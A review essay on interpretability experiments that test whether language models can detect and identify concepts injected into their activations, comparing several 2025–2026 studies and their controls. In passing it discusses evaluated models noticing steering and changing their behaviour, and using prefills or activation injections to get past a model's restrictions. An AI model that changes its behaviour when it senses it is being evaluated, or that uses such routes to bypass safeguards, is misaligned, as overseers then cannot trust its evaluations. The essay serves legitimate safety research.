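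This result is less impressive than it sounds. The choices come from layer 62, and the information drops off before the output, so they show what an observer can read from the model more than what it would write. The model also chose some concepts disproportionately often. With the introspection document, 43% of all its choices were "programming", whichever concept had been injected. Identification and detection don't always go together either. Detection was at chance under the prompt with the best identification. Across prompts, the two had a correlation of 0.68 in Qwen-32B, but were not significantly correlated in the two larger models.

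Evaluators rarely steer towards concepts like bread or cats, but one small side experiment used a vector closer to their concerns. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected, as a vector, the difference between the ordinary model and a version that finetuning had made broadly misaligned. They don't count the result as detection. The probability of "yes" rose by an average of 2.0 percentage points when they asked about an injection, but by 16.6 points on debatable questions such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

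### Detecting without identifying

Detecting an injection and naming the injected concept, such as bread, may be two separate steps. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) graded them separately in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, which repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models. The table gives the rates at the best layer for each measure, as a share of coherent answers.

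| Model | Detection | Correct identification | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

So a model that claimed an injection usually didn't name the right concept. Qwen's wrong answer was "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (75%). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. It may be a default word for Qwen, which answers "Name a word" with "apple" 97% of the time. Llama almost never does, so the frequency of "apple" among its wrong answers remains unexplained. Another post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B*, also disputes the Llama results.

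Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is. They base this on the wrong guesses, which tended to be concrete, common and pleasant whatever the injected concept was. If the model had partial access to the content, they argue, its errors should be related to the concept, as when someone guesses "cake" for "bread". But the grader was told to accept anything in the same semantic neighbourhood as correct, so "cake" would not have counted as an error. The grading therefore partly guarantees that the errors are unrelated to the concept. The same leniency, though, makes the low identification rates stronger evidence that detection is content-agnostic.

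Three further experiments give better support for separating the two steps.

In the first, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's prewritten "Ok." with the concept word, so that the model appeared to have answered the instructions with "Bread." This hint raised correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, from 6.1% to 23.8%, and detection by at most 11.4 points. The stray word on its own, with no vector injected, did not lead either model to claim an injection.

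When the vector was switched off at the end of the question, Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less often for vectors added at layer 50 or later. Apparently, the model has what it needs to say "yes" by the time it starts answering, but it often names the right concept only if the vector keeps pushing it towards that word.

The timing of the answers also fits this. Qwen produced "apple" and other wrong guesses about 12 words into its answer. Correct names came later, after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 at layer 35. If the model had recognised bread when it detected the injection, the correct answer should not have taken longer than the wrong one. It looks more as if the model defaults to "apple" unless the vector has had time to steer the answer to the correct name.

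The direction of an injected vector affects whether the model answers "yes", even when the model can't report what the direction represents, so "content-agnostic" can't mean that any disturbance will be detected. Random vectors had little effect in the experiments by Lindsey and by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, and Claude detected some kinds of concept more easily than others. This pattern would arise if several detectors for meaningful directions all fed a single signal that something is unusual.

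Qwen-32B matched digits to concepts even after the vector was removed. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows that the effects of steering persist in the cache, not that the model recognises them as the result of an injection. A model that had read about death would also have "death" in its cache and might pick it from a list. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. They claim only that later processing can read the injected concept and use it in an answer, not that the model represents the concept as a foreign thought.

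### Does injection simply push towards "yes"?

All of these detection results depend on the model answering "yes". A vector strong enough to change what a model talks about might also make it more likely to agree with anything, or less confident in its usual "no". Researchers can test for this by keeping the injection and changing the question.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected one of ten concepts into Llama 3.1 8B while it read a sentence such as "The door opens slowly", then asked whether it had detected an injected thought there. They subtracted the logit of "NO" from the logit of "YES" to measure which answer the model favoured and by how much. Logits are the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. Without an injection, the difference was −3.96, a clear preference for "NO".

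The strongest injection, at the first layer, raised the difference by 3.19. If every increase over the baseline counts as a detection, this gives an accuracy of 97.3%. But the same injection raised the difference by 3.22 for factual questions whose answer is "no", such as whether the Earth is flat. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by −0.01 on average. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the apparent detection is entirely a general push towards "YES".

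The raw numbers also show that the 97.3% meant little. A shift from −3.96 to −0.77 raises the chance of "YES", as opposed to "NO", from about 2% to about 32%, so even at the best setting the model was still more likely, on average, to answer that it had detected nothing.

*Introspection or entropy?* (2026), a post about similar tests on 14 open models from five families, compares the shift towards "YES" on a detection question with the shift on factual questions. The difference averaged only +0.013 across all models because large differences in opposite directions cancelled out. Qwen-1.7B moved 4.14 further towards "YES" on the detection question and Llama-3B 3.27 further, while Qwen-32B and OLMo-7B moved about 2.8 less. The near-perfect match in Llama 8B is therefore not typical.

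The post attributes the variation to the model's confidence before the injection. An injection seems to pull firm answers towards indecision, so a firm "no" moves towards "yes", a firm "yes" moves towards "no", and an undecided answer hardly moves. Factual questions such as "Is the Earth round?" generally followed this pattern. The reversed detection question, "Was this a control trial?", gave confusing results. A model that detects injections should move towards "no" on this question, and by more than on the factual questions. Mistral-123B did move towards "no", while its factual answers moved towards "yes". Qwen-14B moved strongly towards "yes", the answer that denies an injection.

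The objection also applies to identifying the concept, because once the model has said "yes", the active vector alone can supply the word "bread". The post calls this concept leakage. Hahami and colleagues leave concept naming out of their tests for the same reason, citing Morris and Plunkett, who described the problem as causal bypassing in 2025. To separate recognition from leakage, the post asks whether the model detects an injected thought about a particular concept, such as oceans, and injects either that concept or an unrelated one, such as masquerades. The right concept did not produce significantly more "YES" than the wrong one in any of the 14 models.

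This counts against the claim that models identify the injected concept, but not against the claim that they detect an injection. A model that registers only that something is unusual would also respond equally to the concepts of oceans and masquerades, as Lederman and Mahowald would predict.

### Which results the objection reaches

It fully covers the yes-or-no detection that Hahami and colleagues tested in Llama 3.1 8B. Whether it covers the other experiments depends on their controls.

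Lindsey did test unrelated questions, but he counted answers instead of measuring logits. *Introspection or entropy?* objects that the same shift in logits can change the answer to one question and have no noticeable effect on another. If the logit for "yes" starts 10 below the logit for "no", adding 3 raises the chance of "yes" from 0.005% to 0.09%, which is too small a change to notice in a sample of answers. If it starts 2 below, adding 3 raises the chance from 12% to 73%. Claude may be surer that humans can't breathe underwater than that nobody has injected a thought. Without logits for Claude, this can't be settled. Leakage could also explain why the model names the injected concept in Lindsey's experiment, since the vector stays on while the model answers. Lindsey largely accepts this, and thinks the initial detection is what needs explaining, since a steered model would be expected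 to talk about the concept anyway.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoid the leakage objection by removing the vector. A member of the group made this point in the comments on the post, adding that leaving the vector on also adds noise to the answer. But their factual controls have the same weakness as Lindsey's. They report that injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points for questions with an obvious answer, but a large shift in logits could produce a change that small. When the model was unsure of the facts, as with "Do snakes have eyelids?", the probability of "yes" rose by as much as 25.8 points, and with some documents it rose more than it did for the question about injection.

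Comparing the paper's results with and without the document on introspection is more informative. Without the document, injection raises the average probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, a shift of about 0.4 in logits. With it, the probability rises from 0.8% to 39.9%, a shift of about 4.4. These logit shifts are approximate because the probabilities are averages over many vectors. The vectors and the question are the same in both cases. The model was slightly more confident of "no" without the document, so a pull towards indecision should have shifted it at least as far as with the document, but it shifted only about a tenth as far. A push towards "yes" that is constant or depends only on confidence can't explain this, so the document must change how the model uses what the injection left in the cache.

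With the document, however, Llama 3.3 70B gave "yes" a probability close to 1 before any injection, and the injection lowered that probability. The post's account predicts this, so the reversed effect of the document in this model may be weak evidence about introspection.

Lederman and Mahowald tested whether steering biases the model towards "yes" on questions that resemble the one about injection. They kept the announcement that something would happen on half the trials but asked Qwen about impossible or absurd things. At layer 30 and their highest strength, the steered model claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of cases. In 16%, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Direct factual questions had shown almost no such effect, so a control with plain questions can miss a bias that the wording of the experiment brings out. In these layers, the detection rate for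 real injections was still higher than either figure. This suggests that the combination of steering and suggestive wording produces some of the "yes" answers, perhaps a large share, but not all of them.

Lederman and Mahowald also steered the model while it judged from a transcript whether another model had received an injection. At many layers, it answered "yes" about as often as it did about itself, although it had no evidence about the other model. At some early layers, it answered "yes" much less often about the other model, and the first version of their paper interpreted this difference as a sign that a model has direct access to its own state. They have since withdrawn that interpretation, because the prompt about the other model was longer, and "yes" became just as rare when they wrote an equally long prompt about the model itself. The difference partly returned when they used a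 short prompt about another model, but they no longer have much confidence in it.

The logit lens results are some evidence of detection. When Qwen and Llama answered "no" despite an injection, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher in the middle layers than it was without an injection, then fell again towards the output. On plain factual questions, injection lowered this ratio in most layers. A general push towards "yes" should have raised it for both kinds of question.

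### Finding the altered sentence

Another way to address the objection is to ask a question that can't be answered with "yes". Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 8B ten short, neutral sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked the model which one. They wrote the start of the answer, up to the word "SENTENCE", and took the number with the highest logit as the model's choice. They tested each set of sentences ten times, injecting into a different sentence each time, so neither the content of a sentence nor a bias toward certain numbers could raise the score above chance.

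With the vector injected at layer 2 and a strength of 5, the model picked the right sentence 88% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. At layer 3 its accuracy was 76%, and from layer 11 of 32 onwards it did no better than chance. In a related test, two sentences received the vector at different strengths, and the model had to say which injection was stronger. Swapping the strengths cancelled out any preference for one position. The model was right up to 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and it did better when the strengths were further apart.

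Hahami and colleagues' objection to yes-or-no detection doesn't apply to these results, because a push towards "yes" favours no sentence over another, and a general loss of confidence would only bring the score closer to 10%. The same small model that seemed to detect nothing has information about where the disturbance was and roughly how large it was, and can use it in an answer. Hahami and colleagues suggest that attention heads just above the injection pick out the altered sentence and that turning this into a number takes several more layers, which would explain why late injections fail.

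However, Hahami and colleagues don't report a test of whether the injection simply draws attention to the sentence. For yes-or-no questions, the decisive control was an unrelated question under the same injection. The equivalent here would be to inject a concept into sentence 4 and ask which sentence is the saddest, or which one mentions a dog. If the model tended to answer "4" to those too, it would just be naming the sentence that stood out. The study's prompt also tells the model that one sentence contains an injected thought, so the task has no false positives and can't show whether the model would have reported anything unasked.

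Claude did best with vectors added two thirds of the way through the network, where Llama 8B was at chance, so the two experiments may well depend on different mechanisms. A vector added at layer 2 passes through almost the whole network, much as a changed word would, so the model could be finding the altered sentence the same way it would find one with an out-of-place word. Ruling that out would require putting a real out-of-place word in the text and testing whether the model can tell the two apart.

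## Experiments that set text against injection

In the detection experiments, the model had an unusual state but no unusual text to compare it with. Two papers compare text and injection directly, and their results seem to conflict. Claude models distinguish an injected concept from the sentence they are reading, while open models largely fail to distinguish an injected vector from an instruction to obsess over something.

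### An injected word over an unrelated sentence

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey considers whether an injection makes the model hallucinate text. A vector for "bread" comes from the model's state after it reads that word, so adding the vector while the model reads another sentence might have the same effect as inserting the word into that sentence. The model would then be misreading its input rather than noticing its own state.

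To test this, he paired 50 words with everyday sentences such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly." He added each word's vector only at the tokens of its sentence. In one run, he asked the model what word it thinks about when it reads the sentence, and in a separate run, he asked it to repeat the sentence. Both prompts included the instruction "Answer immediately."

A program checked whether the repeated line matched the original exactly, ignoring capitalization. For the other prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 received the model's answer and a list of ten words that included the injected word, and picked the closest match. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time. A pair counted as a success only if the model passed both tests, so the chance level for the combined score is at most 10%.

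Opus 4.1 could do both at medium strengths and in a certain range of layers. With the bread vector injected over the clock sentence, that means answering "bread" to one prompt and copying the clock sentence in reply to the other. Its best layer was about two thirds of the way through the network, as in the detection experiment. At their best settings, all the models scored well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 scored highest. Lindsey left out the variants of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 trained to avoid refusals because they did not keep to the answer format.

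The result depends on the prompt's wording. Lindsey mentions, without giving figures, that the Opus models did much worse when he removed "Answer immediately." He therefore treats the experiment as proof that the ability exists, not as a measure of how general it is. The drop may be partly due to the model having only five tokens to name its word. An answer that starts with "When I read this line" would use them up before it got to "bread".

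The experiment counts against the idea that an injection overwrites the text, but the architecture makes this unsurprising. The layers below the injection are unaffected, so an attention head there can still copy the sentence. Lindsey doesn't find the result very surprising either. He suggests that the model uses different attention heads for each request, and that these read either from different layers or from different directions within the same layers. He does find it notable that the request determines which kind of information the model retrieves.

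The experiment does show some identification. The vector is no longer active when the model answers, so it can't directly force the word into the answer. But the experiment doesn't test detection, because the question presupposes that the model has some word in mind. Without an injection, the clock sentence might bring "time" to mind, and that would be a valid answer. The model also never states that "bread" was absent from the text. The prompt labels one kind of information a thought and the other a line, so the model only has to report the one requested.

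### Words put in the model's mouth

The prefill experiment uses the same sentences but does ask the model about the source of a word. Lindsey wrote the model's answer for it, so it appeared to have replied "bread" to the clock sentence. The user then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude models typically said it was an accident, which is correct in the sense that they hadn't chosen the word.

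A model could work this out by rereading the text and considering what it would have said, or by looking back at its state just before the answer, which already contained a prediction of the next word. To find out whether models use the earlier state, Lindsey changed that state and left the text unchanged. He added the vector for the prefilled word at the tokens of the sentence, so that the concept of bread was active before "bread" appeared.

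In a certain range of layers, Opus 4.1 then disowned the word significantly less often. When it accepted the word, it sometimes made up a reason for having thought of bread. In one of Lindsey's examples, the model backed away from its reason because it was so odd, but Lindsey still counted the response as accepting the word.

He tested 50 sentence-word pairs with no injection, with the matching vector and with the vector for some other word. If any disturbance were enough to make the model less sure of itself, the vector for aquariums would also lead it to accept "bread". He compared models by how far the matching vector lowered the apology rate below the lower of the rates in the other two conditions, so a general disturbance can't account for the difference. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drops, and many other models showed smaller ones.

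Another control tested timing. Adding the matching vector at the user's later question, instead of at the sentence, did not produce the effect, so the concept had to be present before the word it seemed to explain. This control is important because a vector that simply made the model more favourable to bread should work at least as well when it is active during the judgement.

The words were the same in every condition, so the model can't be judging from them alone. Lindsey concludes that it checks the answer against its earlier intention. He suggests that "concordance heads", a kind of attention head, could do this by comparing the word that appeared with the word the earlier state was about to produce. Injection worked best at a layer slightly over halfway through the network. The layer that worked best in his other experiments had no effect here, so the mechanism probably differs from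 the one behind reports of injected thoughts.

A simpler explanation is that the vector may make the clock sentence seem partly about bread, so "bread" becomes a sensible answer when the model is asked what word comes to mind. One of the 50 sentences was "Fresh bread was baking in the oven", and hardly anyone would call "bread" an accident after that. An injection might make "bread" seem equally natural to the model after the clock sentence. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence under injection, but a model can copy words correctly even if its representation of their meaning has changed. On this account, the model still consults an altered state, but that state need not resemble an intention.

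An injection that goes unnoticed changes how the model judges text. Without the injected vector, Opus 4.1 recognises that a word prefilled in its turn doesn't belong there. With the vector, it accepts the word as its own and makes up a reason for choosing it. This could matter for safety, because prefills are a common way to get around a model's restrictions, and Claude is trained to turn away from them. Someone who could write to the activations might be able to disable that defence, although an experiment with single harmless words doesn't show that this would work for a harmful reply.

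### When the text already contains the answer

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of introspection has to meet two conditions, privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access requires that the correct answer depend on something in the model's state that nobody could work out from the input alone. Second-order computation requires that the report come from a representation about another representation, such as "my normal state was altered". They compare the second condition to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain a description of those values and act on it.

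Two tests that don't rely on detecting injections fail the condition of privileged access. In a test by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), a model reads sentences about everyday actions, some unethical, along with labels computed from its own activations. It then predicts the labels of new sentences, apparently by monitoring its activations. But the labels also matched what the sentences meant. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical judgements used to define the labels, so that the labels no longer followed the meaning, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. For another set of labels, a simple classifier that saw only the word embeddings did at least as well as the model.

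The other test, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), gives a model a false claim, for example that Rome is the capital of France, and measures from its activations how strongly it represents the true and the false answer. The model has to predict which of three levels each measurement falls into. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on only the embeddings of the two names in the claim, here "France" and "Rome". On a balanced test set, where guessing gives 33%, the models had scored 39% to 47%, and the classifier scored 49% to 53%. The comparison isn't fair, because the classifier learned from 450 examples and the models from 30, but it does show that much of the answer can be predicted from the text.

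Injection experiments don't have this problem, since the text is identical with and without the vector. Singh and colleagues accept that these experiments meet the condition of privileged access by design, but they dispute the interpretation of what the model accessed. In Lindsey's detection experiment, "somebody changed my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model that answers "yes" on those trials could have detected either one.

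### A prompt that imitates an injection

To separate the two, Singh and colleagues needed trials on which the model's state is unusual although nobody has added a vector to its activations. They created these trials by placing about twenty sentences, which they call the "gaslight" prompt, before the description of the experiment. For sushi, the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with sushi, that sushi is life, that it can't stop thinking about sushi and that it must bring up sushi in every response.

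In the two-way design, the model is told that the researcher injects a thought on half of the trials, and it must say whether this happened. This is close to Lindsey's question, except that some trials now contain the gaslight text, for which neither answer is quite right. In the three-way design, the model is told that on a third of the trials the researcher injects a thought, on another third he manipulates the prompt to make the model talk about a certain word, and on the rest he does nothing. The model starts its answer with the number of one of these options, whose order varies, and then names the concept if it believes there was one.

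The researchers used 32 concepts, from olives and Zurich to justice and vagueness. On injection trials, they added the concept's vector at every token of the final question, "Trial 1: What do you detect?", and for most models turned it off before the answer. The exception was Gemma 3 27B, whose answer they also steered because a vector in the prompt alone had no effect on it. They tried several layers and strengths for each model and reported the setting at which the model detected injections most accurately.

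### What a detector of anything unusual would score

A hypothetical example shows why the additional condition matters. Suppose a model contains a detector that responds to anything unusual. It goes off on 2% of trials without an intervention, 60% of trials with a vector and 60% of trials with the gaslight text. In an experiment without gaslight trials, the model catches 60% of the injections with a 2% false positive rate, which would seem to be strong evidence that it can tell when somebody changes its activations.

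In the three-way design, the same detector signals to the model that something is unusual, but not the cause. If the model then picks one of the two causes at random, its answers look like this.

| What happened (invented numbers) | "Nothing" | "Thought injected" | "Prompt manipulated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Vector | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Gaslight text | 40% | 30% | 30% |

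The rows for the vector and the text are identical because the detector carries no information about the source. The model is still right on about 53% of all trials, compared with 33% by guessing, because it can recognise most trials on which nothing happened. If it could also identify the source whenever the detector went off, it would be right on about 73%.

A preference for one label can make the model look even better. Suppose it calls every disturbance an injection. It then labels 60% of the vector trials correctly, twice as many as before, but it also gives that label to 60% of the gaslight trials, and its overall accuracy is still about 53%. Testing whether a model can identify the source therefore requires comparing its answers on the vector trials with its answers on the text trials.

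### How five models answered

*Can LLMs Introspect?* lists five models in its methods section and gives results for all of them (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B), but its discussion refers to three tested models. Its introduction mentions four that often mistake the gaslight text for an injection. That count probably leaves out Qwen2.5-72B, which almost never reported anything.

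In the two-way design, Llama 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of very few false positives and a substantial number of detections. Singh and colleagues remark that if such answers were evidence of introspection, Llama 70B would be much better at introspection than Claude. But both models also reported injections on gaslight trials. The table shows how often the other three models claimed that somebody had injected a thought.

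| Model | No intervention | Vector | Gaslight text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Llama 8B responded to the text and the vector at nearly the same rate. Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often after reading the text as after receiving a vector. Its detection rate for vectors averaged 11% across concepts, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, so it probably detected a few concepts often and most hardly ever.

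With a third option available, none of the models reliably separated the two interventions. Llama 70B performed near chance and chose "thought injected" disproportionately often, while Qwen3-32B was strongly biased toward answering that nothing had happened. Gemma also failed to separate them. When Llama 8B received a vector, it chose the injection option on 28.9% of trials and the prompt option on 30.0%. After the gaslight text, it chose them on 30.9% and 37.1% of trials, respectively.

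Singh and colleagues also ran a version of the three-way test written as a conversation. The table shows three models' answers, except for a few that were invalid.

| Model | What happened | "Nothing" | "Thought injected" | "Prompt manipulated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| | Vector | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| | Gaslight text | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |
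| Llama 3.1 8B | Nothing | 43.0% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| | Vector | 39.6% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
| | Gaslight text | 32.2% | 30.1% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Nothing | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| | Vector | 91.2% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| | Gaslight text | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Llama 8B performs close to chance, and Qwen2.5-72B nearly always answers "nothing". Llama 70B clearly detects the vector, since it reports some intervention on 78% of the vector trials and on only 34% of trials without one. But it attributes the intervention to the prompt on 37.6% of the vector trials, where the prompt was unaltered, and on only 27.7% of the trials with the gaslight text.

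These answers may still contain a little information about the source. When Llama 70B reported an intervention, it described it as an injection 52% of the time after a vector, 38% after the gaslight text and 34% when nothing had happened. However, it also detected the vector most often, followed by the text. A model that calls large disturbances injections and small ones prompts would produce the same ordering without using any information about their source. An experimenter could rule this out by comparing a weak vector with a strong text, so that the size of the disturbance no longer indicated the right answer.

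The low rate on gaslight trials is also odd because a model can recognise the text without access to its activations, by reading the twenty sentences that tell it to talk about sushi. Yet Llama 70B answered that nothing had happened on 55% of these trials, so a lack of introspection can't be the only cause. The model may not have connected the instructions with the option "prompt manipulated", or it may have treated them as ordinary instructions from the user. All the prompts also told it to start its answer with the number, which left it no room to reason first.

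The choice of layer may have made the task harder too. For the main comparison, Singh and colleagues selected layer 2 of 80 in Llama 70B and layers between 2 and 8 in the other models. Injections this early may most resemble a change to the text. The search also covered much later layers in Llama 70B, which didn't give more accurate detection. In Qwen3-32B, however, it stopped at layer 31 of 64, short of the region two thirds of the way up where Claude did best.

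### Whether confusing the source means lacking access

Singh and colleagues accept that a model could genuinely monitor the content of its states without knowing how those states came about. They claim only that the existing reports give no evidence that models track changes to their activations in particular, which is what the term "steering awareness" implies. They also think one could probably train a model to distinguish injection from prompting.

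Llama 8B shows that a model can have access to an injection and still be poor at attributing its source. Hahami and colleagues found that it could often pick out the sentence that carried an early injection, but when Singh and colleagues asked it what kind of disturbance had occurred, it did little better than guess.

The gaslight text, like any prompt, also changes the model's state. Lindsey measured this kind of change by telling models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as aquariums. He then computed how closely the state's direction matched that of the aquarium vector. In every model, the match was closer than for other unrelated words. The effect was weaker when he told the models not to think about aquariums, but it persisted in most of them. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as the direct instruction.

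One line of the gaslight text is "Think about {} constantly", with a concept such as sushi filled in. A model that monitored its state accurately would probably find sushi unusually active on a gaslight trial, just as it would after an injection. In the two-way design, the model can only answer that somebody put a thought into its mind or that nobody did. The first answer isn't unreasonable after twenty sentences about sushi, particularly when the model has just read that it can't stop thinking about sushi. So the errors in the two-way design are weak evidence against introspection. The three-way design is the better test because it includes the correct answer as an option.

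Models also probably don't report an injection every time they encounter something irregular. Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B did not report one when the word "Bread." appeared out of place in their prewritten reply. The gaslight text, by contrast, repeats the concept about twenty times and orders the model to talk about it. The reports may therefore depend on how prominent some concept is in the model's state rather than on how unusual the situation is overall. Gaslight trials can't separate these explanations, because the text is strange and also mentions sushi repeatedly. An equally strange text that emphasized no particular concept would help decide between them.

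The other condition, second-order computation, is harder to test. Singh and colleagues describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of the state vector exceeds a threshold. The rule could detect injections reliably, and its reports would be causally linked to the state, but it wouldn't represent the state as its own in any interesting sense. It could pass the three-way test if injections lengthened the vector more than text did. Singh and colleagues therefore say that passing their test would not demonstrate introspection in the strong sense.

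They suggest looking for further signs that a feature represents something about the model's own processing. Other parts of the network should use the feature as information about that processing, for example to hedge an answer. The feature should also respond to an injection that leaves the length of the state unchanged, but not to a long state without an injection. A feature that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to various kinds of abnormality.

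This last suggestion makes the gaslight result more ambiguous. A monitor for abnormal processing should respond to an obsessive prompt as well as to an injected vector, so the models' answers in the two-way design are what we would expect from such a monitor. The answers are evidence against a monitor that specifically detects injections, but not against every kind of self-monitoring.

Models' confusion between text and injection offers only limited reassurance to evaluators who rely on steering going unnoticed. A model that notices something strange may still become suspicious and change its behaviour, even if it wrongly blames the prompt. Reports of injection would also be an unreliable way to detect steering in ordinary use. Gemma claimed an injected thought on almost half of the gaslight trials, so an insistent system prompt might trigger such reports more often than actual steering would.

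### Choosing a channel and inferring one

The two papers need not conflict, because they set the model different tasks. In the test with the clock sentence, Lindsey tells the model which information to report. "Repeat the line" requires the text, and "Tell me what word you think about" requires whatever concept is active. The model has to use the right information for each request, but it doesn't have to determine how the concept of bread became active.

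Singh and colleagues leave the model to infer whether a concept came from the text or from an injection. To answer correctly after a bread injection, it has to detect that bread is unusually active, check whether the text accounts for this, and, if the text doesn't mention bread, infer that the cause lies elsewhere. After a gaslight text about bread, the same check should find the twenty sentences and lead the model to identify the text as the cause. Lindsey's result suggests that Claude has access to both the text and the injected concept, but it doesn't show that Claude compares them. The open models apparently don't compare them well, at least when they have to answer immediately.

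The prefill experiment fits this explanation, although it comes from the paper with the more favourable results. In it, the model does have to infer whether a word came from its own intention or from somewhere else. It seems to decide by checking whether the word matches its earlier state, which works unless someone has altered that state. Once Lindsey adds the bread vector, the word matches, and the model wrongly concludes that it intended the word. Even the most capable model he tested often failed to discount the altered state.

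The models differ too, so Claude might do better than the open models on the three-way test. Singh and colleagues couldn't test this because nobody outside Anthropic has access to Claude's activations. The best layers in the two papers are also far apart, and a later injection leaves more of the network's processing of the text unaltered and available for comparison.

A more direct test would combine the two designs. An experimenter could give the model a text full of references to sushi, inject the vector for bread on the same trial, and ask which concept came from the prompt and which from a change to its activations. The two concepts would swap roles on other trials. Every trial would be unusual in the same way, so the model couldn't succeed through a general sense that something is unusual or by favoring one concept or label. It could succeed by elimination, since the text mentions sushi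 and not bread. That would still be source attribution, because the model would have to notice that bread was active and that nothing in the text explained why.

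## Evidence from inside the network

A model's answers alone don't show why it says "yes" after an injection. Circuit studies look for the cause by changing parts of the network while the model answers, mainly through activation patching. The experimenter runs the same prompt with and without the injection, then copies one component's output from one run into the other. If restoring a component's ordinary output in the injected run stops the model from reporting an injection, the report depended on that component. If copying the component's altered output into the ordinary run makes the model report an injection, that output was enough to cause the report.

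### How Gemma arrives at "yes"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They used Lindsey's prompt, injected vectors for his 50 words and 450 others at layer 37 of 62, and had another model grade the answers. Gemma detected 38.2% of the injections and gave no false positives. It detected 55 of the 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others. Garlic and thunderstorms were among the easiest, while it always missed irony, karma and pillows. Claude, by contrast, had done best with abstract nouns.

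The absence of false positives depends on details of the prompt. Lindsey's prompt gives each trial a number, and Macar and colleagues used only the numbers 1 to 10. Some higher numbers caused false reports, and "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma report a thought about apples. False positives also rose, and detection fell, when they didn't tell the model about injections and just asked whether it noticed anything unusual.

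They then tested whether some vectors just push the model towards "yes". If this effect were linear, reversing the vector would push the model towards "no". They took pairs of concepts, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the difference in both directions. Among pairs of concepts that Gemma detected fairly often, both directions led to detection in 23.3% of cases, compared with 3.2% among pairs that it rarely detected. A linear push can't explain this, but the loss of confidence proposed in *Introspection or entropy?* still could, because a disturbance in either direction might weaken a firm "no".

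To find the mechanism, Macar and colleagues looked at the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time. When they replaced the layer 45 MLP's output with its average output without an injection, detection fell from 39.0% to 24.2%, a larger drop than for any other layer. They then used transcoders, separately trained networks that approximate an MLP with a large number of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of content, and found two groups of features that mattered for detection.

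"Gate" features promote the default answer "no". They lie mostly in layers 45 to 61 and are typically most active when there is no injection. In ordinary text, the most important one responds just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no". When the researchers returned up to 200 gates to their normal activity during injected runs, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' lowered activity into runs without an injection made Gemma report one on up to 25.1% of trials.

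"Evidence carriers" are features in the layers just after the injection that suppress the gates. Each becomes more active as the vector gets stronger in a particular direction. Some respond to a specific topic, such as geological terms for "granite", while others respond to informal interjections. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and no small group has much effect. Restoring 441,000 carriers to their normal activity reduced detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. In the injected runs examined most closely, removing the carriers' influence roughly doubled the main gate's activity.

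A simplified version with two carriers shows how features that only increase with strength can produce a gate that responds to both directions:

c₁ = max(0, α), c₂ = max(0, −α)

g = max(0, b − w(c₁ + c₂)) = max(0, b − w|α|)

Here α is the injection strength along one direction, c₁ and c₂ are the carriers, g is the gate's activity, b is its activity without an injection, and w is how strongly the carriers suppress the gate. The gate is most active at α = 0 and becomes less active as α moves away from 0 in either direction.

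In Gemma, different concepts activate different carriers, which act on the same gates. Fonseca Rivera and Africa report a similar convergence in models trained to detect steering, whose later layers rotate different vectors towards a shared direction. This would explain how a model can detect an injection without identifying it, as Lederman and Mahowald found, since the gates respond in much the same way to concepts as different as bread and granite. Macar and colleagues tested identification separately by starting the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about". Restoring the gates reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so naming must rely largely on other parts of the network.

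The circuit evidence makes a simple bias towards "yes" a less likely explanation, because the 200 features that most promote "yes" had no measurable effect on detection. But the gates also respond to "no" in ordinary text, so they may help the model deny that humans can breathe underwater. If an injection also suppresses them on questions like that, the circuit may only explain how an injection weakens a firm "no". Macar and colleagues don't report the gates' activity on unrelated questions. They do find that the main gate is suppressed less for concepts that Gemma misses, such as monuments, so the effect of a disturbance depends on its direction.

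### Post-training and hidden detection

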